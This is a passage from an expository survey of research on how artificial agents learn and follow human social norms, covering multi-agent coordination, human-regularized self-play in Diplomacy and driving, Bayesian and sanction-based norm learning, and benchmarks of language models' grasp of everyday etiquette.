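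In other cases, the agent still needs a few example pairs to work out which action goes with which situation. The researchers showed this with networks that compress pictures of handwritten digits into codes. Without pairs, a new network arranged its codes in the same pattern as the old one but assigned them to the wrong digits. With eight pairs, it assigned them correctly. In a speaker-and-listener task, the discriminator gave a clear advantage with two to four pairs but none with zero or one. In all three test domains, the method with some number of pairs did as well as competing methods with twice as many.

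Too small a sample of unpaired data can make things worse, since an agent that sees only one action will learn to use only that action. Tucker and colleagues say this failure is easy to spot, because the agent fools the discriminator while its rewards in self-play fall. They also warn that training produces a discriminator that can recognise unusual behaviour, which somebody could use to single out people who do not act like the majority.

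### Staying close to people in Diplomacy

The groups in these experiments consisted of programs, but researchers have tested a related approach for human groups in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe but can hardly win without help from others. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

Pure self-play does poorly in no-press Diplomacy. DORA, an agent that learned without human data, reached superhuman strength in a two-player version, where cooperation has no value. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that DORA averaged 13% of the points in a tournament of the full game, where an average player gets a seventh, or about 14%.

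Their own agents use a technique called piKL, from *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. It begins with an anchor, a policy cloned from records of human games, which gives a probability τ(*a*) that a person would choose move *a*. The agent then looks for good moves but pays a penalty for straying from the anchor. Once the search has run long enough, the agent chooses each move with a probability proportional to

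τ(*a*) × e^(*Q*(*a*)/λ),

where *Q*(*a*) is the estimated value of the move and λ is the weight of the penalty. Imagine that people choose move *a* 90% of the time and move *b* 10% of the time, but *b* is worth 0.1 more. With λ = 1 the agent plays *b* about 11% of the time, with λ = 0.1 about 23%, and with λ = 0.01 almost always. If the two moves are worth the same, it plays *b* 10% of the time whatever λ is. So human habit decides between equally good options, and a small λ lets the agent abandon the habit where it is clearly a mistake.

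This explains why a light penalty can make an agent both stronger and more human-like. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), a search with λ = 0.001 beat the same kind of search without a penalty by about 5% in score and about 6% in predicting human moves. With λ = 0.1, it predicted human moves as well as the cloned policy and played much better.

Bakhtin and colleagues built this into self-play to train an agent called Diplodocus. During training, it treats the other players as a mixture of types, some close to the human anchor and others more calculating, while it plays with a low λ itself. In their tournament of 200 games, each with one program and six people, two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%, higher than any other participant who played more than two games. The margins of error were about four points, so Bakhtin and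 colleagues do not claim it is better than the best human players.

They also tested starting from the cloned policy and then running ordinary self-play. An agent trained this way drifted away from human play during training, and it scored 15% against a mixed population of programs, compared with 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's theorem, a better start is enough to help, but the theorem assumes strategic complements and exact best responses, and nobody has shown that training in Diplomacy meets either condition. In a game this complicated, training apparently has to keep pulling the agent towards human behaviour throughout.

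The anchor needs human data, and the amount depends on the game. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applied the approach to the cooperative card game Hanabi and tested it in two large experiments with people. It worked better than training an agent to respond to a plain clone, but its main limitation was that the clone needed a lot of data.

### Half an hour of human driving

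Driving seems to need much less data. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained a policy to imitate 30 minutes of recorded human driving, then penalised self-play agents for departing from that policy. The penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the imitation policy brakes 90% of the time in a given situation and the agent brakes 80% of the time, the penalty is about 0.04. If the agent brakes only 10% of the time, it is about 1.76.

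The agents were tested on 10,000 unfamiliar traffic scenes. When one agent drove among recordings of human drivers, the penalty cut its collision rate from 27.3% to 14.7% but raised its rate of off-road driving from 7.0% to 9.3%. When the same agent controlled every car, the collision rate fell only from 8.9% to 6.4%. We should expect this difference if the human data mainly taught the agents how people drive, since agents that meet only their own copies can manage without knowing that. The cloned anchor itself drove poorly, reaching its goal in only 44% of scenes with recorded traffic, compared with 76% for the agents that trained with it.

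A faster simulator later allowed far more practice. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained agents on about 60 years of simulated driving, again with small amounts of human data. The table gives results among recorded human drivers, where "at fault" means that the agent caused the collision:

| Training | Human data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Off-road |
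|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of human data cut at-fault collisions to a third, while ten minutes made collisions more common overall. Increasing the data from three hours to thirty brought no clear further reduction in at-fault collisions. The agents anchored to human data also had milder crashes, with 2% of their at-fault collisions exceeding 15 miles per hour, compared with 23% for agents trained by self-play alone. They kept more distance, gave way at junctions and took about two thirds longer to finish a scene. Agents without human data rushed because their training rewarded them more for arriving sooner.

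These numbers are limited evidence about real traffic because the recorded cars follow fixed tracks and cannot brake or swerve in response to the agent. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well the agent would perform on real roads. In the 200 hardest scenes, the at-fault rate was between 2.1% and 2.8%. Each scene also lasts only nine seconds and takes every car's starting position and destination from the recording. Starting in the correct lane with a goal just ahead gives the agent a strong hint about which side of the road to use, so the scenes mostly test pace, spacing and who gives way.

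Other recent work varies the source of the human influence. *SPACeR* (2025) replaces the small clone with a large pretrained model of human driving. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a driving policy to an unfamiliar city through self-play on that city's map, with no recordings of its drivers. A map may well show which way each lane runs, but it cannot show local customs that are not marked on the road.

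### When there is nothing to observe

An agent may also have to work with a stranger whose behavior it has never seen. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, suggest that it should then avoid arbitrary conventions. In their example, two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers, and they earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. Because they have no way to tell the levers apart, they can only choose at random, so they match one time in ten and average 0.1 points.

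If the prize for one lever is reduced to 0.9, players who stick to the nine better levers match one time in nine and average 0.11. They could instead earn 0.9 every time by both choosing the 0.9 lever, which each can pick out because it is the only one that differs from the rest. Self-play never finds this answer, because two agents that train together can agree on, say, the third lever and earn the full point. When Hu and colleagues paired agents from separate self-play runs, the agents failed to coordinate.

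Ordinary self-play trains an agent to maximise the reward it earns with its partner. Other-Play, the method Hu and colleagues propose, maximises the average reward when a random symmetry of the game relabels the partner's policy. A symmetry is a relabelling that leaves the game's rules and payoffs unchanged, such as swapping two of the 1-point levers. Under Other-Play, an agent that always pulls the third lever meets a partner who pulls any of the nine 1-point levers at random, so it averages 0.11 points. No symmetry can move the 0.9-point lever, so the agent learns to pull that one. Hu and colleagues proved that when players share no labels for states and actions and every designer uses Other-Play, no designer can do better by switching to another method.

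They then applied it to Hanabi, where players cannot see their own cards and must rely on hints from their partner. Swapping the card colours leaves the game unchanged, so during training each agent saw the colours in its own random order. They trained 12 agents with each of four methods, one of which included an extra task of predicting whether a card was playable. Scores are out of 25:

| Method | With training partner | In cross-play |
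|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.0 | 2.5 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.9 | 15.3 |
| Self-play with prediction task | 24.1 | 17.7 |
| Self-play with both | 24.1 | 22.1 |

The first column does not show the severe failure in the first row. Other-Play greatly reduced this failure, although the prediction task alone helped slightly more. Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play with the best agent from the last row and with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.8 points with the best agent from the last row and 9.2 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 21.0 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random numbers, so a good cross-play score does not guarantee success with people.

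Other-Play can leave agents with more than one optimal plan. In a game from *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), two players choose between two equivalent levers twice and see each other's first choice before making the second. If they match the first time, they can both repeat that choice or both switch, and either plan is optimal under Other-Play. An agent that repeats will fail to match one that switches, so the designers would need a further convention to choose between the plans.

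Other-Play also does badly in a group that already has an arbitrary convention. If everyone in a community pulls the third lever, an agent trained by Other-Play will pull the 0.9 lever and earn nothing, while an agent that had watched the group once would earn 1 point every time. The original driving game has no equivalent of the 0.9 lever, so an Other-Play agent can only choose a side at random, whatever country it enters.

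Language-model agents have a different difficulty, because the words in a game's description suggest conventions to them. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. The first player can signal with a lamp without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall and show the animal. If the partner reads the lamp correctly with probability *q*, the signal is worth 20*q* − 10 points on average. It therefore beats the certain 5 points from showing the animal only when *q* is above three quarters, which two strangers with no agreed code have no good reason to expect.

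Many models signalled anyway. In one game Gemini 3 Pro intended the lit lamp to mean "cat" and GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog", and each had written out reasons for thinking its reading was the usual or natural one. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it went from showing the animal in about 75% of games to 5%, even though the copies had no consistent code to rely on. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played the safe strategy from the start. Results for newer models are mixed. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 show the animal more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol showed it much less often than GPT-5.2.

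A short instruction to avoid any signal that could be swapped for an equivalent one led the tested models to consistently remove the wall. Hayler and colleagues found that the same instruction did harm in games where the players could have built up a convention as they played, because the agents kept choosing the safe option and never formed one.

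## How can an agent learn rules that are upheld by punishment and approval?

An agent that knows a social norm may still need a reason to follow it, because norms often require agents to give up something they want. A hungry agent that obeys a norm against picking the neighbours' apples goes without those apples, whereas a driver who learns that a country keeps left benefits from keeping left too. The apple norm, like the norm against staring, may also be hard to discover, because newcomers seldom see anyone break it and can mistake obedience for preference.

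*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) gives an example from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Ethnographers found that Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. An artificial agent that watched them to learn how to make arrows might conclude that feather colour is unimportant because it doesn't affect how an arrow flies. But when one man used bright feathers, on unusually long arrows, the others mocked him. Their mockery is better evidence of a rule than the other men's consistent use of dark feathers.

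### Inferring a rule from what people do

Behaviour can still reveal a rule if people put up with some inconvenience to follow it. Bayes' theorem gives the general form of the inference:

P(rule | acts) ∝ P(rule) × P(acts | rule)

The first term on the right is the prior, the probability the agent assigned to the rule before it saw anything. The second is the likelihood, the probability that people would act as they did if the rule were in force. The agent calculates the same product for the case where there is no rule, then scales the two results so they add up to 1.

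Suppose a newcomer to a college thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the lawn is off limits. If it is, each person who needs to get to the other side will walk round it with probability 0.9. If it isn't, most people will take the short cut, and only 0.2 of them will walk round. The newcomer sees three people walk round:

- with the rule: 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.0729
- without the rule: 0.9 × 0.2³ = 0.0072

The probability of the rule is now 0.0729 / (0.0729 + 0.0072), or about 0.91. If a fourth person walks straight across, it falls to about 0.56.

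The detours are evidence of a rule only because they are inconvenient. If the lawn is so muddy that 85% of people would avoid it anyway, the same three detours raise the probability that a rule exists only from 0.1 to 0.12. A learner therefore needs a good estimate of what people would do if there were no rule.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that make this inference in Markov games. The agents eat apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Three experienced agents follow five norms, including a ban on taking apples from someone else's territory and a duty for cleaners to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted. A fourth agent watches them and considers 68 possible norms. For each norm, it plans how an agent that wanted apples but obeyed that norm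 would act, and assigns higher probabilities to moves that are better under that plan. These probabilities play the same role as the 0.9 and 0.2 in the lawn example.

To simplify the problem, the learner also assumes that everyone shares the same norms, so it can pool evidence from all the agents it watches. It assumes too that the others already know these norms for certain, so it doesn't have to work out what each of them believes.

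Over 13 runs, the learner became confident of most of the five norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learn by trial and error from sanctions needed millions. The learner did badly on the norm that farmers must pay the cleaner in apples, giving it a probability of only about 0.4. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed, so the learner tended to conclude that they had no such duty.

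The learner also came to believe in many norms that nobody was following. By the end it had found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real, which is roughly four real norms and nine imaginary ones. One imaginary norm prohibited moving when the river was more than 55% dirty. Nobody had ever done so, but only because the cleaner never let the river get that dirty. Other mistakes came from overlapping rules. The method updates each rule separately, so three detours round the lawn would count in full towards "keep off the lawn" and again towards "keep off the lawn on weekdays". In a full Bayesian calculation, once the first rule explained the detours, there would be little reason to believe in the second.

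### From learning a norm to creating one

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also replaced the agents one by one as they reached the end of a fixed lifespan, to see whether norms would outlive the agents that first held them. A ban on eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Lifespans of 600 steps weren't enough to preserve the duties reliably. A new agent could learn the ban from all five others, since everyone obeyed it, but could learn the duties of its role only from the one other agent with that role. The agents in this experiment also reconsidered every ten steps which of their suspected norms to obey, and often dropped a long task such as cleaning the river halfway through, which left newer agents with even less to observe.

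In another experiment, three learners came to agree on several norms, although they started with no norms in force and no experienced agent among them. The lawn example shows how this can happen. Suppose that Ann and Ben are both new, and each thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the lawn is off limits. Ann walks round it three times to be safe. Ben takes her detours as a sign that she knows of a rule, raises his probability to 0.91 and starts walking round the lawn as well. Ann misreads Ben's detours in the same way and becomes convinced too, although there was no rule when they arrived.

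Learners make this mistake because the method has each of them assume that the others already know the norms. In an established community the assumption is roughly true, and it helps a newcomer learn the existing norms quickly. In a group made up entirely of newcomers it is false at first, but by acting on it the learners can create norms that they then share.

Many of the norms that emerged were useless. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan attribute this to a penalty they built into their agents for breaking any norm the agents believe in, which makes them follow a pointless rule as readily as a useful one. Because this penalty is built in, the experiments explain how agents can work out what a norm requires, but not why they should obey it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan reply that designers can often make machines want to comply, but that doesn't help with agents that somebody else designed.

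### Learning from punishment

Punishment can give an agent both evidence that a norm exists and a reason to obey it. Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 0.1 probability that a rule forbids walking on a lawn, and then walks across it. If somebody shouts at walkers half the time when there is such a rule and one time in a hundred when there isn't, a single shout raises the newcomer's estimate to about 0.85. If nobody shouts, it falls to about 0.05.

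*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) uses sanctions to create norms among reinforcement learners. The agents can punish one another with a "zap". A first zap freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second one soon afterwards deducts 10 points from the target and temporarily removes it from the game. Whenever one agent is close enough to zap another, everyone in the group learns what the first agent could see and whether it fired, and not firing counts as approval.

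Each agent uses these reports to train a classifier, a neural network that predicts from an image of the scene whether the group would punish the agent in view. The agent then earns a small bonus for zapping when its classifier predicts punishment, and receives a penalty twice as large for zapping when it doesn't. The agent gets no bonus for obeying the group's norms, but it learns to obey them because being zapped reduces its reward.

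*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests measuring how far someone follows a norm for its own sake by how little their compliance depends on outside rewards. By that measure, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents comply for the norm's own sake, while Vinitsky and colleagues' agents comply to avoid being zapped as punishment, though they punish others partly for the sake of punishing.

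The bonus can turn a slight tendency into a firm norm. The classifier's training gives equal total weight to zaps and to occasions when an agent did not zap, even though zaps are much rarer. The classifier therefore predicts punishment for any behaviour that gets zapped more than average. For example, agents that still fire almost at random might happen to zap grey agents on 3% of occasions and coloured ones on 2%. If the two kinds appear equally often, a well-trained classifier will predict punishment for the grey ones. Agents then earn a bonus for zapping grey agents, which widens the gap.

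Vinitsky and colleagues tested the agents in two games. In one, berries of one colour grow faster the more of the field that colour covers, so a group does best by planting a single colour. Half the agents get twice as many points from red berries as from the other colours, and the other half get twice as many from green. All the agents also have an incentive to eat rather than plant. In the other game, apples grow only if the group concentrates on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution. An agent's colour shows what it has recently been working on, and grey usually means it has been eating without working.

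Groups with the classifier earned more in both games than groups that used the same learning algorithm without it, even after subtracting what they lost to punishment. In the berry game, the leading colour came to cover more than half the field on average. The gain came from whom the agents zapped, since the number of zaps was about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game.

Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers. If agents happen to plant a lot of blue early on and zap those who don't plant, the classifiers learn to label planting blue as approved. From then on, an agent that switches to red risks punishment, even though half the group would be better off with red and the other half would be no worse off.

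A norm that works well can remove the evidence that agents learned it from. Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifiers after 50 million steps because, when training continued, the group's earnings rose sharply and then declined. One possible reason is that once punishment had eliminated a behaviour, the classifiers received no more examples of it and stopped classifying it as wrong, which allowed it to return. Another is that agents kept accidentally zapping cooperative agents, and the classifiers learned to recommend this. Freezing the classifiers avoids the decline, but they then can't adapt if the group's norms change.

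Vinitsky and colleagues trained all the agents together, so their experiments are about how norms form. The same classifier could in principle teach an existing norm to a newcomer, because it needs only a record of past sanctions. The researchers suggest that self-driving cars could share such a record and use it to adapt to different cities' driving customs. People seem to learn about punishment similarly. According to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, they adjust how they punish after watching others do it.

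### Rules with no direct benefit

Societies also enforce many rules that seem to do nobody any good, such as what colour to wear at a funeral. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule "silly" if obeying it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else. They stress that such a rule may matter a great deal to the people who follow it, as the Awá's rule about feathers does. Two lines of research suggest that silly rules can help a group indirectly.

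In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) placed reinforcement learners in a world with 24 kinds of berry, one of them poisonous. A berry is normally worth 4 points, but starting 100 steps after an agent eats a poisonous one, each berry it eats is worth only 1. By then the agent has usually eaten many other berries, so it is hard to tell which one caused the drop.

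Some groups of agents had no rule about berries, others had a taboo against the poisonous one, and a third set had both that taboo and one against a harmless berry. An agent that broke a taboo appeared to the others in a different colour. Agents could punish each other with a beam. Each hit took 35 points from the target and 20 from the punisher, but a punisher who hit a rule-breaker also received 35, for a net gain of 15. Punishing therefore gains points on average only if more than 20/35 of the hits, or about 57%, land on rule-breakers. Agents that fire at random lose points, so they have to learn to recognise and hit rule-breakers before they can benefit from punishing.

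The groups without a rule never learned to avoid the poison. Groups with one taboo learned to punish accurately before they learned to avoid the forbidden berry, since agents had little reason to avoid it until others reliably punished those who ate it. Groups with two taboos at first ate more forbidden berries and punished more often than groups with one, but later they ate fewer, even though twice as many kinds were forbidden. They also kept punishing accurately, whereas some of the groups with one taboo went back to punishing agents who had done nothing wrong.

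The likely explanation is that a second taboo gives agents more rule-breakers to recognise and punish early in training, and the skill they gain carries over to the rule that matters. But the group as a whole loses 20 points each time an agent punishes a rule-breaker. In the 2020 preprint, the second taboo raised the group's total earnings only in the middle of training. The abstract of the published version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), states more broadly that the second taboo improves overall returns.

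The researchers supplied the colour change, the reward for punishing and both taboos, so the agents had to learn only to enforce and obey preset rules. In Vinitsky and colleagues' berry-planting game, by contrast, the agents' own behaviour determined what the group punished.

Silly rules may also help by giving people information about one another. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, when somebody might break an important rule at a group member's expense, that member gains 1 point if a bystander is willing to punish the violation and loses 1 if not. Staying in the group is therefore worthwhile only if more than half of the others are punishers, ignoring the small loss from signalling a willingness to punish. Members don't know what share of the others are punishers, but silly rules give them extra chances to see whether a bystander would punish, with nothing else at stake.

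This information is most useful when confidence is low. Someone who has seen 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers would estimate the share of punishers at 0.6, and one more non-punisher would lower that only to 0.59. Someone whose experience is equivalent to just 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers also starts at 0.6, but a single non-punisher lowers their estimate to 0.4, and they may leave a group that is worth staying in. If nine out of ten encounters involve silly rules, that person will usually meet several more bystanders before an important rule comes up.

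In simulations with groups of 100, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shook members' confidence in this way while the true share of punishers stayed at 60%. When silly rules governed 90% of encounters and signalling was only a small burden, about three quarters of the groups still existed after 250 time steps, with about 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost more of their members. When the true share fell to 40%, so that members were better off leaving, groups with many silly rules collapsed faster.

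Silly rules are a burden once people learn nothing new from them. When members already had a good idea of how many punishers there were, and signalling was relatively demanding, the groups with the most silly rules broke up first. The argument therefore supports rules that are easy to follow in uncertain times, but gives much weaker support to demanding ones in a settled community.

### When sanctions are unclear

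In these simulations, every agent knows exactly what counts as a punishment, but real sanctions are often harder to interpret. A driver who honks, for example, may be reproaching somebody or warning them of danger. Many real sanctions are also private. When Vinitsky and colleagues let each agent learn only from the sanctions it had experienced itself, groups did worse than when all sanctions were public, but still better than groups without a classifier.

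In a laboratory game described in *Punish and Voice*, people could contribute to a common fund, and punishment increased cooperation more when it came with a message about the norm. The simulated agents don't need such a message because an agent's colour already shows what it has done.

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents a harder task. A newcomer answers exam questions alongside two established agents that follow an invented rule, such as including a tick symbol or writing "drendal" instead of "and". If the newcomer follows the rule, the others share their reasoning, which improves its answers. If it doesn't, they reply only "No response." and never explain why. Because the rules are invented, the newcomer is unlikely to know them from its training text.

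Newcomers that could look back at the last ten discussions rarely followed the rule, even when the researchers used a version of Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model than their usual newcomer. Results improved when a second model edited the newcomer's messages to fit in with the established agents. The simplest editor, which imitated their style without trying to state a rule, followed the rule about 61% of the time on average. Rules that required adding a symbol or a fixed phrase were fairly easy to follow, but those that required using a word an exact number of times were followed only 17% of the time.

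Wynn and colleagues then gave the established agents personal habits unrelated to the rule, such as always writing in lower case or using a lot of exclamation marks. The editors copied these habits along with the rule, and those that followed the rule best tended to copy the most habits. Two kinds of editor designed to pay attention to sanctions copied somewhat fewer habits.

The learner often had the evidence it needed to tell a habit from a rule. If one established agent writes in lower case and the other doesn't, and both still receive full answers, lower case can't be compulsory. A learner can infer this from the unpunished omission, just as it can infer from an unpunished walk across the lawn that walking there is allowed.

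Wynn and colleagues also limited messages to 200 words and introduced habits that used up some of that space, such as opening with a sonnet. This didn't help the models either. Gemma 4 31B, the best of the editing models, lost more than half of both its accuracy on the questions and its success with the rule. Children also copy pointless actions, but they copy fewer when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models are imitating behaviour without working out what the group enforces, and that larger models alone won't fix this. Their evidence about larger models is weaker, because the three editing models for which they give averages are all fairly small, and the best of them did about twice as well as the other two on rules without added habits.

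### Learning a bad norm

An agent that interprets sanctions perfectly might still learn something harmful. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that real norms can discriminate against whole classes of people, and that their method might favour harmful or deeply unfair norms in some games. Their classifier learns what a group punishes, whether or not the group ought to punish it. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* raises a related worry that machines learning norms from text may pick up rules people have since abandoned, for instance from old children's stories.

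Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that an agent should at least learn to tell important rules from silly ones. Otherwise, when it can't obey every rule, it may give them equal weight and drive dangerously fast to avoid breaking a dress code. It may also expect dress codes to vary as little between countries as rules against speeding do. But ignoring silly rules could also do harm. If people judge how well their group enforces its rules partly by watching the silly ones, a large number of machines that neither follow nor enforce those rules would leave people with less evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether self-driving cars could have this effect on human drivers, but leave the question open.

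## How well do language models know human norms, and do they act on them?

The learners described so far had to discover a community's rules from what its members did or punished. A language model starts with an advantage, because its training text includes many advice columns, novels and complaints in which people approve or disapprove of one another. But a model that can say what people approve of may still fail to notice which norm applies in a given situation, or may break the norm when it gets in the way of a goal, so knowing norms, recognizing when they apply and following them need separate tests.

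### Three stages of learning

A language model first learns to predict text. To continue the sentence "He took a phone call in the middle of the job interview, and the interviewer", it should give "frowned" a higher probability than "applauded", which requires some information about job interviews. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, use an example from a 2016 paper on AI safety to show how much language models changed what a designer has to specify. A cleaning robot should throw away stray candy wrappers but put stray phones aside for their owners. Researchers expected it to be very hard to write a reward function that captured this kind of common sense. A language model already has the information that phones are more likely than wrappers to belong to somebody, so a user can tell it to behave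 like a human janitor.

People seldom write down what everybody takes for granted, so text leaves out a good deal. Text also contains both good and bad conduct. A model that predicts text well has to continue a bully's lines as accurately as a teacher's, so prediction alone doesn't determine which of the two the model should sound like.

Developers train a language model to act on particular norms in a second stage, which uses human ratings or written principles. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that score well. In Constitutional AI, a model makes many of these comparisons itself by checking answers against a written list of principles.

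A reward model usually treats the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)),

where *r*_A and *r*_B are the two scores. If 60% of raters prefer A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap is the same whether all the raters slightly favour A or two communities have opposite norms and one of them supplied more raters. A language model trained only to maximise the score will give answer A every time, including to members of the smaller community.

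Wynn and colleagues object that ratings and principles also fix the target in advance, while real norms vary between groups and keep changing. The third stage, when somebody uses the model, can partly make up for this. The prompt can name a country, assign a role, state the house rules or include examples of how people behave there. It can convey a rule that a club adopted yesterday without changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. But the rule has no effect once it drops out of the prompt, and the model may misapply it even while it is there.

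### Early collections of judgements

Before chatbots were common, researchers tried to teach models norms directly. In 2020 Maxwell Forbes and colleagues released Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of about 292,000 short rules of thumb that paid workers wrote about everyday situations. In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues trained a model called Delphi on about 1.7 million judgements drawn from this dataset and four others. Delphi replied to a described action with a verdict such as "it's rude".

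Critics objected that a single verdict hides disagreement among the people whose judgements went into it. An average can hide it too. On a scale from 0 to 9, an average of 4.5 can come from people who disagree sharply, half rating an action 0 and half rating it 9, or from people who nearly agree, all rating it 4 or 5.

### Predicting approval

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared models with individual people. The researchers combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. A sample of 555 Americans each rated the appropriateness of the behaviour in 50 scenarios from 0 to 9, and each scenario received about 40 ratings. The researchers then asked the models to estimate the average American rating, and measured how far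 each model's estimates and each person's ratings were from the actual average.

GPT-4.5 was off by 0.68 points on average, less than any of the 555 participants. Three models released later in 2025 each beat at least 98% of the participants. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.76 points, GPT-5 by 0.81 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.87.

The comparison somewhat favored the models, because they had to predict the average rating while people gave their own opinions. Suppose half of the participants rate kissing in a cinema 2 and the other half rate it 6. A model that answers 4, the average, makes no error, but every participant is off by 2 points, even if all of them know exactly how opinion divides. Real opinions varied about this much. The median standard error of the averages was 0.32, which with 40 ratings implies a standard deviation of about 2 points. Strimling and colleagues reply that people rating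 appropriateness mostly report what society accepts, so they were in effect estimating the same thing. They also suggest asking people to predict the average. Until someone runs that test, the study is good evidence that models predict American approval accurately, but weaker evidence that they do it better than people could.

The models' mistakes were often shared. This table shows five of the ten scenarios on which GPT-4.5 did worst:

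| Scenario | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | 1.27 | 1.92 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | 7.41 | 7.53 | 6.75 | 6.11 |
| Reading in church | 6.43 | 2.73 | 8.05 | 2.35 | 4.92 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | 5.29 | 7.70 | 2.15 | 3.03 |
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | 3.02 | 8.85 | 7.85 | 8.42 |

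Strimling and colleagues suspect the models missed that mumbling, though generally frowned upon, is the considerate way to talk in a cinema. They also suspect that films and novels led the models to overrate how appropriate it is to kiss there. People who rated reading in church were probably thinking of hymns and prayers. Across all 555 scenarios, the errors of any two models correlated at between 0.29 and 0.60, so checking one model's answer against others is less of a safeguard than it seems.

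These ratings also measure only part of a norm. They come close to what Bicchieri calls normative expectations, but they don't show how many people follow the norm or whether anyone would object when someone breaks it.

### Recognising which norm applies

The scenarios in that study specify both the behaviour and the setting, and the prompt specifies the country. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024), in *NormAd*, varied how much help a model gets. They wrote 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries, based on an Australian educational resource called the Cultural Atlas. The stories never mention the country. In one, Michael eats everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The model has to say whether this was acceptable, unacceptable or neither, and it gets one of three cues:

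| Cue | For Michael's story | Best models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Egypt | 51–56% | not tested |
| Country and a general value | Egypt; appreciation for the host's effort | 59–63% | 91.6% |
| The rule itself | Leave a little food to show appreciation | 71–88% | 95.6% |

The first cue requires a model to have learned the Egyptian rule in training, but with the last it only has to apply a rule it is given, so its errors can't come from ignorance of other cultures. Many of these errors involved stories to which the rule was irrelevant, so the right answer was "neither". In one story set in Mexico, for example, Alex shares his lunch with a friend who turns up unexpectedly, and the rule supplied is about complimenting the food. Even when given the rule, the better models averaged only 42% on such stories, compared with 98% for people. They did best on stories in which somebody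 followed a norm, which Rao and colleagues take as a sign that models lean towards agreeing.

Models also did better on stories from English-speaking countries than on those from a group of African and Islamic countries. Larger models and better preference training raised scores, but more for English-speaking and European norms than for African and Islamic ones. So preference training can improve a model's grasp of norms overall while widening the gap between regions.

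Rao and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, which are now outdated. The strongest was GPT-4, which may have had an advantage because it also generated the stories. The human figure for the second cue comes from only 36 stories, which students from India, China and South Korea judged for their own countries. The Cultural Atlas records each country's dominant customs and leaves out regional and class differences.

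*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests models with video instead of written descriptions. It contains 1,853 questions about 1,077 clips from body-worn cameras, asking what the wearer should do next. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud. Helping is cooperative, but stepping straight in is dangerous, so the best of the five options is to get to dry ground first. The model has to choose both the best action and the best justification for it.

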